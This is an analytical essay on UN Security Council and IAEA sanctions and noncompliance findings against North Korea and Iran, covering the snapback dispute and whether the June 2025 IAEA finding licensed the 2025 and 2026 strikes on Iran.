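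The Security Council responded to further tests with further sanctions, and by resolution 2397 of December 2017 these covered most of North Korea's trade. States may not buy North Korean coal, iron, textiles, seafood, machinery or timber. They may sell the country no more than 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year in total, and they had until December 2019 to send North Korean workers home. The trade bans worked as intended while China enforced them, and North Korean exports fell by more than four-fifths in 2018.

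The Council was more cautious at sea. A foreign navy normally needs the consent of the state whose flag a ship flies to board it on the high seas, and the Council has never lifted this rule for North Korea. In 2006 it only called on states to inspect cargo "as necessary". In resolution 1874 of 2009 it asked them to seek the flag state's consent to an inspection, and if the flag state refused, it had to send the ship to a port to be inspected. Since 2016 states have had to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea that passes through their territory. Resolution 2397 also requires them to seize ships in their ports, and allows them to seize ships in their territorial waters, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the ships have carried banned goods.

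In September 2017 the United States' first draft of resolution 2375 would have authorised force to stop and inspect listed ships on the high seas. China and Russia would not accept it, and under the adopted text inspections still require the flag state's consent. A navy that blockaded North Korea today could not use the sanctions as legal justification.

### Enforcement after the Russian veto of 2024

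The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so a single veto can keep them in force, as with Iraq. But the Council had to renew the panel of experts that investigated violations every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, purchases that the sanctions forbid.

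The United States and ten of its allies and partners set up a replacement that October, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) draws on information from their governments and on public sources. The members warned 35 countries in advance that the report would name them, and printed replies that contained something new. According to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans still work abroad, and they earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Some of them build military drones in Russian factories.

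Those wide ranges suggest how much the governments are guessing. The team is also easier to dismiss than the old panel, which included Russian and Chinese experts. But its main finding, that nearly all the workers are in China and Russia, is hard to explain away. Both countries voted for the ban, and either can veto any UN response to their breaking it.

Western governments continue to add their own sanctions. In October 2026 the European Union listed North Korean and Russian targets in its largest package so far, which mostly concerned Russia's arms industry (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). Later that month eleven countries and the EU promised to keep enforcing the UN measures. North Korea replied that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear-weapon state (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement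 backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*).

### Iran from exposure to referral

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that the United States already knew about at least some of this work. Inspectors visited the sites in February 2003. By November Director General ElBaradei had a long list of breaches. Iran had imported uranium without declaring it, tested centrifuges with uranium gas, enriched a little uranium with lasers and separated a little plutonium.

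The Board held off on finding Iran in noncompliance while Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany and suspended enrichment. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, and on 24 September the Board made the finding.

In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the IAEA Board based its finding of noncompliance on breaches described in the 2003 report, while acknowledging that Iran had made "good progress" in correcting them. Since 2003, however, Iran had broken off its suspension of uranium conversion, which the Board itself described as voluntary and not legally binding. Board members could fairly answer that they had spared Iran a finding earlier only because it had promised the suspension. Iran could still say that the Board had found it noncompliant over old breaches because it had ended a concession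 it was never obliged to make.

The Board adopted the finding by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions and only Venezuela against. According to the Indian news site Rediff, the sponsors had discussed milder wording with Russia and China in exchange for their open support, but both abstained. India, which was hoping for nuclear trade with the United States, voted in favour. The Board put off the referral, and the Arms Control Association reported that Jack Straw, the British Foreign Secretary, said Iran was getting another chance to address concerns about its programme.

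In January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume research on centrifuges at Natanz. At a meeting in London, Russia and China agreed to refer Iran to the Security Council on the understanding that the Council would not act before March. On 4 February the IAEA Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) lists Cuba, Syria and Venezuela as voting against. Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had abstained in September, now voted in favour. So did Egypt, after the sponsors added a passage about ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, which everyone took as a reference to Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost the wider access the protocol had given them.

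### Did the Board exceed its powers?

Iran has always maintained that the referral was unlawful. Its Foreign Minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, set out the case in a letter to the UN Secretary-General in March 2008. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Noncompliance under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute means diverting nuclear material to military use, and the inspectors have to establish it. They never reported any noncompliance by Iran.
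2. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state only if the Agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. ElBaradei repeatedly stated that Iran had diverted none of its declared material.
3. The Board may also notify the Council of a threat to peace, but no report by the Director General had described Iran's programme as one.
4. The Council itself never determined under Article 39 that Iran threatened the peace, so it could not use Chapter VII.
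5. The Council turned voluntary steps into legal duties. Mottaki cited a letter of March 2006 in which a senior British diplomat had discussed doing this with his American, French and German colleagues.

The first two points depend on the word "declared". The inspectors had accounted for the material Iran had declared, but the dispute was over what it had left out. In September 2005 the Board noted that the Agency could not yet rule out undeclared material or activities. The Statute also does not limit noncompliance to diversion, and it leaves the finding to the Board, whatever words the inspectors use.

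The third point fails because the Agency may notify the Council of open questions without declaring a threat. In 2005 the Board relied on the provision that allows this, as well as on Article XII.C.

Mottaki's fourth point was right about the wording of the sanctions resolutions on Iran. The Council invoked Article 41 but did not expressly declare a threat to the peace, although it had declared one over North Korea. Most lawyers would answer that the Council implies such a decision when it uses Article 41, but the omission was deliberate and pleased Russia. His fifth point describes the Council's actions accurately enough but does not show that they were illegal, since the Charter lets the Council impose duties that no treaty contains. Because the Council could have taken up Iran's programme without the Board's referral, a flaw in that referral would probably not have invalidated the sanctions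 either.

He also argued that the case had lapsed, because by early 2008 Iran and the Agency had closed all six questions on an agreed list. But ElBaradei told the Board that June that one major issue remained, the possible military side of the programme. Iran said some of the documents behind this suspicion were not authentic, and feared that answering them would expose its missile secrets.

### The UN sanctions and the larger ones that followed

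The Council adopted six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. One of them, resolution 1835, only repeated earlier demands. The other five were these:

| Resolution | Vote | What the Council added |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14 to 1 | A binding demand, under Article 40, that Iran suspend enrichment |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15 to 0 | A ban on nuclear and missile-related trade, and the first asset freezes |
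| 1747, March 2007 | 15 to 0 | A ban on Iranian arms exports, and more asset freezes |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14 to 0, with 1 abstention | A call to inspect the cargo of certain Iranian ships and aircraft |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12 to 2, with 1 abstention | A ban on selling Iran heavy weapons, a ban on work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and an expert panel |

Russia and China voted for all five resolutions after removing much from the drafts. They protected the power station Russia was building at Bushehr and kept the Council from banning Iranian oil. As with North Korea, inspections on the high seas needed the flag state's consent. Brazil and Turkey voted against resolution 1929 because they had just negotiated a nuclear fuel exchange with Iran and thought sanctions would ruin it.

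These UN measures hurt Iran much less than those the United States and the EU built on them. In the preamble to resolution 1929 the Council noted a "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear programme. Western governments cited this phrase when they began to target Iran's oil and gas, although it banned nothing. Within weeks the US Congress passed a law that penalised foreign companies for selling Iran petrol, and the EU banned new investment in Iranian oil and gas. Japan and South Korea also adopted measures, citing the UN resolution. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil altogether, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. Russia and China objected that all this went well beyond what they had voted for.

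This looks like the effect of a political licence, since governments that had traded freely with Iran could now call stopping a UN obligation, or nearly one. But American control over dollar payments could explain it instead, and 2018 provides a rough test. That May, President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with the deal. The EU opposed him and made it illegal for European companies to obey the American sanctions. The companies left Iran anyway, and its oil exports fell further than they had in 2012.

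The United States could therefore do severe economic damage without a finding or a new resolution. But in 2018 it could not get the cooperation of European governments, which had written much of the 2012 embargo. This suggests that the findings and resolutions mattered more to governments than to oil traders.

### Nineteen years without a second finding

After 2005 the Board did not formally find Iran in noncompliance again until June 2025, although it had several occasions to do so. In 2007 Iran stopped applying a rule that required it to report new facilities as soon as it decided to build them. In 2009 it admitted that it was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The Board called the failure to declare Fordow "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but did not make a formal finding of noncompliance. The IAEA's legal adviser had argued earlier that year that withholding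 design information was hard to classify as noncompliance in itself. The Board also had little to gain from another finding, because the Council was already imposing sanctions based on the first.

In December 2015 the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, gave his final assessment of whether Iran's nuclear programme had a military side. He concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's Board then closed the matter as part of the nuclear deal.

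A new dispute began in 2019, when inspectors reported traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared. They eventually had unanswered questions about three such places, and in 2023 accepted a possible explanation for one. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated the other two, and complained that the Agency was relying on false documents from Israel. The Board passed critical resolutions in June 2020, twice in 2022 and twice in 2024, but did not find Iran in noncompliance in any of them. After the June 2022 resolution, the IAEA had to remove its monitoring cameras at Iran's request. The day after the November 2024 resolution, Iran announced that it would start up large numbers of advanced centrifuges, a step the Congressional Research Service also records.

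Iran responded to the Board's criticism by letting inspectors see less or by enriching more uranium. Each round left the Agency knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme, and a state that wanted to attack could cite the growing uncertainty. Defenders of the Board can argue that Iran would have done both anyway once the nuclear deal had failed.

### Resolution 2231 and the fight over snapback

Under the 2015 deal Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. In resolution 2231 the Council endorsed the deal and promised to end its six earlier resolutions once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps. The IAEA confirmed this in January 2016. American negotiators feared that Russia would later veto any attempt to restore the sanctions, and the parties agreed on a procedure for restoring them that a veto cannot block.

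Any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

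The Trump administration was the first to try to use the snapback procedure, in August 2020, two years after it had left the Iran nuclear deal. The Council's president that month, the Indonesian ambassador Dian Triansyah Djani, replied that a state that had withdrawn could not invoke the procedure. Most members agreed with him, including America's European allies. The Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, announced in September that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government treated them as being in force.

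Britain, France and Germany gave their own notice on 28 August 2025, and the Council failed to adopt the resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Russia and China then proposed delaying the sanctions' return until April 2026 to allow more talks. Prothom Alo's *Iran sanctions look set to return as last-ditch UN push fails* (2025) reports that nine members voted against the delay and four for it. In the view of the three European governments and the United States, the sanctions returned on 27 September.

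Russia, China and Iran say that the UN sanctions on Iran never returned. In a joint letter in October 2025, they argued that Britain, France and Germany had stopped keeping their own promises under the nuclear deal and so had no standing to complain about Iran. The three European countries had made a similar argument to Pompeo about the United States. Unlike the United States, however, they had never left the deal, though in 2023 they kept some sanctions that they were supposed to lift.

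A second objection concerns procedure. According to a letter in the records of the United Nations (2025), a participant must refer its complaint under the deal itself before going to the Council. The Europeans made such a referral in January 2020, and they say they tried in good faith to resolve the dispute. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that anyone acted on the referral. No court is likely to decide whether these steps were enough, and each government applies the answer it prefers.

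The Council voted on the dispute again on 17 September 2026. The United States proposed renewing the expert panel on Iran, which resolution 1929 had created, before its mandate ran out on 26 September. Eleven members voted in favour, two abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the proposal. The Russian delegation said that resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that Iran's programme was no longer on the Council's agenda, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the panel's members had never been appointed, and Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee it was meant to serve had no chair.

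In the General Assembly debate that followed, China blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The EU's delegate said a panel was still greatly needed.

Snapback was designed so that no veto could stop the sanctions from returning, and it worked. But governments have to enforce sanctions, and two of the countries best placed to trade with Iran deny that these sanctions exist. Russia at least does not claim that the resolutions on North Korea have lapsed.

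### Why nobody went to war

The wording of the resolutions only partly explains why sanctions did not lead to war. Iran was not subject to any earlier authorisation of force that states could revive, and the new resolutions did not provide one because they cited Article 41, which covers only measures short of armed force. States had a possible legal basis for force against North Korea. In June 1950 the Council had recommended that members help South Korea repel the North's invasion and "restore international peace and security in the area", which is very close to the phrase that American and British lawyers later relied on for Iraq. But the American officials who considered a strike in 1994 worried about artillery aimed at Seoul, and nothing suggests that better legal wording would have changed their minds.

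Russian and Chinese bargaining did more to discourage war, at least while it lasted. Both governments voted for sanctions on condition that the Council did not authorize force, and the United States accepted weak resolutions to get their votes. An attack would have ended that cooperation. But Russia and China could only make war less attractive, and their opposition had not stopped the invasion of Iraq. By 2022 they had also stopped voting for new measures, and that May they vetoed further sanctions on North Korea.

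Fear of retaliation fits the record best. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and after 2006 the North was increasingly likely to be able to answer an attack with a nuclear weapon. In 2017, when North Korea had more Council resolutions against it than ever, American officials again talked about a limited strike and again held back. Iran could retaliate with missiles, through Hezbollah's rockets on Israel's border, or by disrupting oil shipping in the Gulf, and for years American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were within its reach. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were much less able to retaliate when Israel bombed their reactors. By the end of 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences, and it attacked Iran's nuclear sites six months later.

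Evidence about Iran's intentions also mattered, so fear does not explain everything. In November 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that this judgment had tied his hands on the military side. Iran was then under a noncompliance finding and two rounds of UN sanctions, but these did not outweigh the judgment that it was not building a bomb.

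Sanctions probably took the place of force for a time, most clearly between 2010 and 2013. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his defence minister were pressing for an attack, while several of their security chiefs opposed one. American and European officials argued that sanctions should have time to work, and some European governments backed the oil embargo partly because they feared an Israeli strike. Talks followed and led to the 2015 deal. Iran still came under attack in these years, as saboteurs damaged its centrifuges with a computer virus and assassins killed several of its scientists. These operations may also have made open war seem less urgent.

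In the Korean crisis of 1994, both sides thought sanctions might start a war, so sanctions are not always the peaceful option. They are also harder to propose as a substitute for war once they have visibly failed. North Korea built its arsenal under some of the heaviest sanctions the Council has imposed. By 2024, after years of American sanctions harsher than anything the Council had adopted, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The snapback procedure, the last major penalty the Europeans held in reserve, had less than a year to run.

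## Did the June 2025 finding license the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026?

The finding gave no government legal permission to attack Iran, and the evidence that it caused either campaign is weak. Israel's prime minister said the country had been preparing to strike for seven months when the Board voted, and the United States did not mention the IAEA in either letter defending its attacks to the Security Council. But Israel did cite the finding in June 2025, and at least one European leader used it to excuse the bombing. When the second war began in February 2026, hardly anyone still cited the finding. The Board did not report Iran to the Council until that September, more than six months into the war.

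### What the Board found and what it held back

The resolution of 12 June 2025 rested on a report the Board had requested the previous November. In it, Director General Rafael Grossi reviewed the uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites in Iran, and concluded that three of the sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had belonged to an organised secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran then kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018, and inspectors did not know where it went next. Some uranium from metal-making experiments in the late 1990s was also missing from the accounts.

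The Board's central finding, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is narrow. It concerns Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly with an inquiry into undeclared material from work that had mostly ended two decades earlier. Other governments were far more alarmed by Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which Grossi had put at over 400 kilograms three days before the vote, according to UN News' *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy*. The Board mentioned that stock, which Iran had declared and inspectors were still checking, only in the resolution's preamble.

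The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and that Paraguay and Venezuela were unable to vote.

The Board also gave Iran a chance to resolve the issues, so a government that attacked the next morning could hardly claim to be carrying out the resolution. The Board postponed both the report on noncompliance and the separate notice to the Security Council that the Statute provides for, and set no date for either. It said Iran should, "without delay", explain the traces, tell inspectors where the material was, and give them documents and access. Once inspectors had verified the answers, the Board would no longer need to consider the matter. It also endorsed a diplomatic solution, "including the talks between the United States and Iran".

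### When did Israel decide to attack?

Israel began bombing Iran early on 13 June. Its targets included nuclear sites, missile plants, military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on the first day of Israel's attack that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, soon after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, and had originally scheduled it for the end of April 2025. President Trump wrote that he had given Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear deal and that this was day 61. American diplomats had begun leaving Baghdad on 11 June, the day before the Board voted.

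These facts make it very unlikely that the vote persuaded Israel to attack, though Israel may have picked the day with the vote in mind. The Board holds a regular meeting every June, and diplomats had known for weeks that a resolution on Iran was coming, so a government planning an attack could easily have waited for it. But Trump's deadline ran out in the same week, and nobody outside the Israeli cabinet can tell which of the two affected the timing, if either did.

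The attack also prevented an inspection. Iran had just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). Five months later the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked about 20 Iranian cities. American and Iranian negotiators had just finished a third round of indirect talks and were preparing for more in Vienna. The campaign again targeted nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). This time the Board had not voted just before the attack. The finding was more than eight months old, and the Board had still not reported Iran to the Council.

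### What the attackers told the Security Council

Governments that use force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council, and their letters are the best place to check whether they used the finding to justify the strikes. Israel reported on the fifth day of the bombing, in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025). Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, wrote the text, and Danny Danon, the ambassador to the UN, forwarded it.

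Sa'ar cited the finding in one sentence of a letter about two pages long. He first accused Iran of deceiving the world and obstructing inspectors, then cited the finding, then complained that Iran had responded to the Board by expanding its enrichment instead of complying. He devoted most of the letter to other grounds: intelligence that Iran had sped up secret work on a weapon, its plan to build 10,000 ballistic missiles in three years, the armed groups it supports, and its leaders' threats to destroy Israel. He called the operation a measure of last resort in the "last window of opportunity", which is the last-chance reading of self-defence, although he never named Article 51 of the Charter. In Xu's view, Israel's failure to notify the Council immediately under that article suggests Israel knew it was not responding to an armed attack.

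The complaint about Iran's response is the weakest part of the letter. After the vote, Iran announced a new enrichment plant, better centrifuges for Fordow and less cooperation with inspectors. But Israel attacked within hours, before Iran could have complied even if it had wanted to. The finding still helped Israel indirectly, because it provoked a reaction that Israel then cited as proof of bad faith. That reaction was predictable, since Iran had responded to earlier Board resolutions in much the same way.

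More seriously, the finding did not support Israel's main claim. Sa'ar alleged secret weapons work in recent months, whereas the Board had condemned poor cooperation over old material. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* notes that the IAEA, in the report behind the finding, had found "no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme". On the day Sa'ar wrote, Grossi told CNN that his agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. The American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one.

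None of this cleared Iran. Grossi had also said he could not assure anyone that the programme was entirely peaceful, and inspectors can miss what a state hides. Israel might have known something that the Agency did not. In that case, Israel's argument rested on its own intelligence, and the finding made it more credible by associating it with inspectors who had not reached the same conclusion.

The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) contains no reference to the finding or to the IAEA. In it, the acting ambassador, Dorothy Shea, claimed collective self-defence of Israel. She wrote that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith or to stop enriching uranium beyond what power stations need. She called the Iranian government a "rogue regime", which is close to calling the country an outlaw, but she based the label on four decades of attacks and threats rather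 than on safeguards.

The omission is odd, because the United States had helped write the resolution and won the vote only two weeks earlier. One likely reason is that American diplomats were telling other IAEA members that the resolution and the bombing were unrelated, and citing the resolution to justify the bombing would have contradicted them. A claim of self-defence also depends on armed attacks, so uranium traces at old sites would have done little to support it.

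Michael Waltz, by then the American ambassador, followed the same pattern the next year. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), he described the new war as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" of the previous June. That relies on the theory, which Xu rejects, that states already at war need no new justification for each attack. Waltz also mentioned shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, American troops in the region, allies, and missiles that he said Iran was building to shield a revived nuclear programme. He cited no IAEA document and no Security Council resolution on the nuclear programme, although in Washington's view the Council's ban on Iranian enrichment had been back in force since September 2025. Lawyers were unimpressed with the reasons he did give, as in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*.

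### Iran's accusation and the replies

Iranian leaders blamed the IAEA within days of the first attack. They called Grossi's report politically motivated and said it had given Israel and the United States an impetus to strike. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi held the Agency and Grossi "fully responsible for this sordid state of affairs".

Iran's own lawyers treated the report differently. In Iran's Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 June 2025* (2025), Ambassador Amir Saeid Iravani called the nuclear threat a pretext and cited the report as evidence. He said it documented no diversion, substantiated no breach and confirmed that Iran had no weapons programme. He did not mention the Board's finding. He was wrong about breaches, because the inspectors had described some of Iran's conduct as contrary to its obligations. A lack of evidence for a weapons programme also doesn't confirm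 that none exists. And his use of the report as reliable proof of Iran's innocence is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was a fabrication that started a war.

Both sides cited the IAEA selectively. Israel cited the noncompliance finding by the governments on the Board, while Iran pointed out that the inspectors had found no current weapons programme. Russia's delegate also relied on the inspectors in February 2026, when he told the Security Council that IAEA reports had never indicated weapons work. He did not mention the Agency's 2015 conclusion that Iran had an organisational structure for such work until 2003.

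Israel's foreign ministry welcomed the resolution on the day of the vote and called for a decisive international response. On 16 June, after Israel had begun bombing Iran, the US State Department official McCoy Pitt told an emergency meeting of the Board that the finding was "appropriate, necessary and long overdue", but denied that it was "connected to Israel's actions in any way". JNS's *US says IAEA censure of Iran not tied to Israeli offensive* reports that in the same speech he said Israel had a right to defend itself and had broken no agreement with the IAEA.

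The denial is believable as a statement about the resolution's purpose. The sponsors had been pressing Iran about the traces for six years, and the European governments wanted a strong record before their power to restore UN sanctions expired in October. JNS describes the finding as opening the door to those sanctions, although the snapback procedure did not legally require a finding. But Pitt could speak only for the drafters, and their purpose did not stop Israel from citing the finding in its letter the day after he spoke.

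In the RUSI commentary, nuclear policy analyst Darya Dolzikova partly agrees with Iran about the politics behind the resolution. The United States and the three European governments had asked for the report and then proposed the resolution, and the Board was divided over it. But she defends the inspectors' conclusions, which repeated what they had reported for years under several Directors General. She also doubts that Iran's obstruction prompted the attack, since Israel gave its own intelligence as the reason, or that complete openness would have prevented it.

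In a letter to the UN in April 2026, Araghchi (2026) also protested that the Security Council, the Board and Grossi had all failed even to condemn the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. He called Israel an "outlaw regime" because it had never joined the NPT. The complaint about silence is unfair to Grossi, who according to RUSI has repeatedly condemned military attacks on nuclear installations. It is fairer to the Board. When the Board passed another resolution on Iran in June 2026, it deplored a year without access to Iran's uranium but did not mention the bombing of the sites where the uranium was stored.

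The Board's silence about the strikes may have helped the attackers more than the finding did. A government considering bombing a nuclear plant can see that the Board has voted against Iran four times since June 2025 and has not yet voted to condemn its attackers.

### Who condemned the strikes and who excused them

Xu reports that many Security Council members condemned the Israeli attack in June 2025 and none endorsed it. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria were among the critics, and about 20 Arab and Muslim-majority states issued a joint condemnation. Japan's foreign minister also condemned the attack, partly because American and Iranian negotiators were still talking.

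Three days later Japan joined the other G7 members in signing a statement. The leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, called Iran the main source of instability in the region, and wrote that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, but they did not mention the finding. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, went further in a television interview, saying that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone.

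Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, drew the clearest link between the finding and the strikes. At the G7 summit she recalled that the IAEA had just reported Iran in noncompliance, and said that "in this context" Israel had the right to defend itself. A breach of safeguards is not an armed attack, so the finding did not establish a legal right to self-defence. But her remarks are what the licensing view predicts, because a leader who wanted to avoid criticising Israel could cite the IAEA's authority to present the attack as a response to a lawbreaker.

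It is hard to name a government that the finding moved from opposing the attack to tolerating it. Most governments that excused the attack were old friends of Israel or the United States, and most that condemned it were not. Von der Leyen had taken Israel's side before, most famously in October 2023, when the IAEA was not involved. Japan did change its reaction within three days, but it did so alongside its closest allies, and the finding predated both reactions.

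In February 2026 the finding played an even smaller part. The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* summarises the Council's emergency meeting and does not report any speaker mentioning the finding. Israel's ambassador came closest when he complained that Iran had fortified its nuclear sites instead of letting inspectors in. Pakistan condemned the attacks as unwarranted, Russia called them aggression and China found it shocking that they had come during negotiations. Colombia's delegate warned that no state may attack another to change its government.

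Other delegates mostly talked about Iran's behaviour outside the nuclear field. Bahrain, speaking also for its Gulf neighbours, denounced Iran's missile attacks on American bases on their territory. Greece also condemned Iran's strikes, but it did mention the nuclear danger. Latvia cited Iran's help for Russia's war in Ukraine, and France cited Iran's violence against protesters. Britain stressed that it had taken no part in the attack on Iran and wanted a negotiated solution.

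Britain and France had both sponsored the finding, but neither cited it to support the American and Israeli campaign. If Iran lost sympathy that day, it was mainly because it was firing on countries that had not attacked it. The Security Council also failed to stop the war. According to Global Issues, one of the Council's recent vetoes blocked an attempt to end the war.

### How the inspections broke down

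The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, for their safety. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Cooperation would resume only if Iran received guarantees for its sovereignty, nuclear sites and scientists, its right to enrich uranium was fully recognised, and its Supreme National Security Council agreed. The law did not make clear who would give the guarantees. Pezeshkian asked President Macron of France what would protect Iran's facilities from another attack even if it cooperated. Dolzikova, who has little sympathy for Iran's other complaints, thinks the question is entirely reasonable.

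Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station and some other undamaged sites over the following months. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran declared the arrangement void after Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions at the end of that month, and had taken no steps to implement it by 12 November. When the Board demanded full cooperation on 20 November, Araghchi formally told the IAEA that the arrangement was over.

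The most serious loss was inspectors' knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the war, they had regularly measured the stock enriched to 60 per cent, which came to about 440 kilograms in June 2025, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. As Davenport reports, much of it probably survived the strikes, and so did some centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran can verify where any of it is.

The bombing made the official grounds for suspecting Iran much stronger. When the Board declared in June 2025 that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, its members were thinking mainly of small amounts left over from a programme that had ended long before. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) repeated the declaration almost word for word, but by then it covered near-weapons-grade uranium that inspectors had been able to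 measure until the bombing.

Iran and the IAEA disagree about who is to blame for the gaps in inspections. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, says that war and the threat of more attacks have made inspections "materially impossible". Grossi answers that inspectors have been available for many months. According to Anews, he told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was withholding information and access at both attacked and unattacked sites, with Bushehr the only exception. His reply is strong because Iran could send the Agency a list of its nuclear material without letting inspectors into a damaged tunnel.

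Iran has a better reason for refusing, though no inspection agency can accept it. ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* explains that Iranian officials fear the United States would use what inspectors learn to choose targets. After UNSCOM's experience in Iraq, that fear is not absurd. Inspectors first need to know the precise location of 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, which would also be extremely useful to an air force. Disclosing it would reassure other governments but expose the material to attack.

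### A referral after the bombing

The Board has passed four resolutions on Iran since June 2025:

| Date | For, against, abstaining | What the Board did | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Found Iran in noncompliance and put off the referral | Announced a new enrichment plant |
| 20 November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Demanded full cooperation and an account of the enriched uranium | Formally ended the Cairo arrangement |
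| 10 June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Regretted a year without a remedy and kept the referral in reserve | Called the resolution "flawed" |
| 9 September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Offered inspections only as part of a wider agreement |

The Board's membership changes once a year, after the IAEA's General Conference in September, so the same 35 states held seats for the last three votes. Between November 2025 and September 2026, four more of them came to support the resolutions and four fewer abstained. The attacks did not win Iran any votes, but members could want the uranium checked without approving of the bombing. The longer Iran withheld the information, the harder it became to justify abstaining.

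In June 2026 the members recalled the June 2025 finding rather than making a new one, and added that Iran had done nothing to remedy it in twelve months. They also reminded Iran of its duties under the Security Council's resolutions of 2006 and 2010, which Iran says have lapsed. According to Press TV's *Iran vows to protect its rights in response to ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* (2026), Iran's diplomats in Vienna promised a response that would protect its rights.

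The 9 September referral was Iran's first in 20 years. Fighting had flared up again that week. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* reports that American forces had just destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and that Iran had hit back at American targets in Jordan. The Arms Control Association reports that Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the IAEA, said on behalf of the four sponsors that the vote was needed to show that safeguards duties "are not optional".

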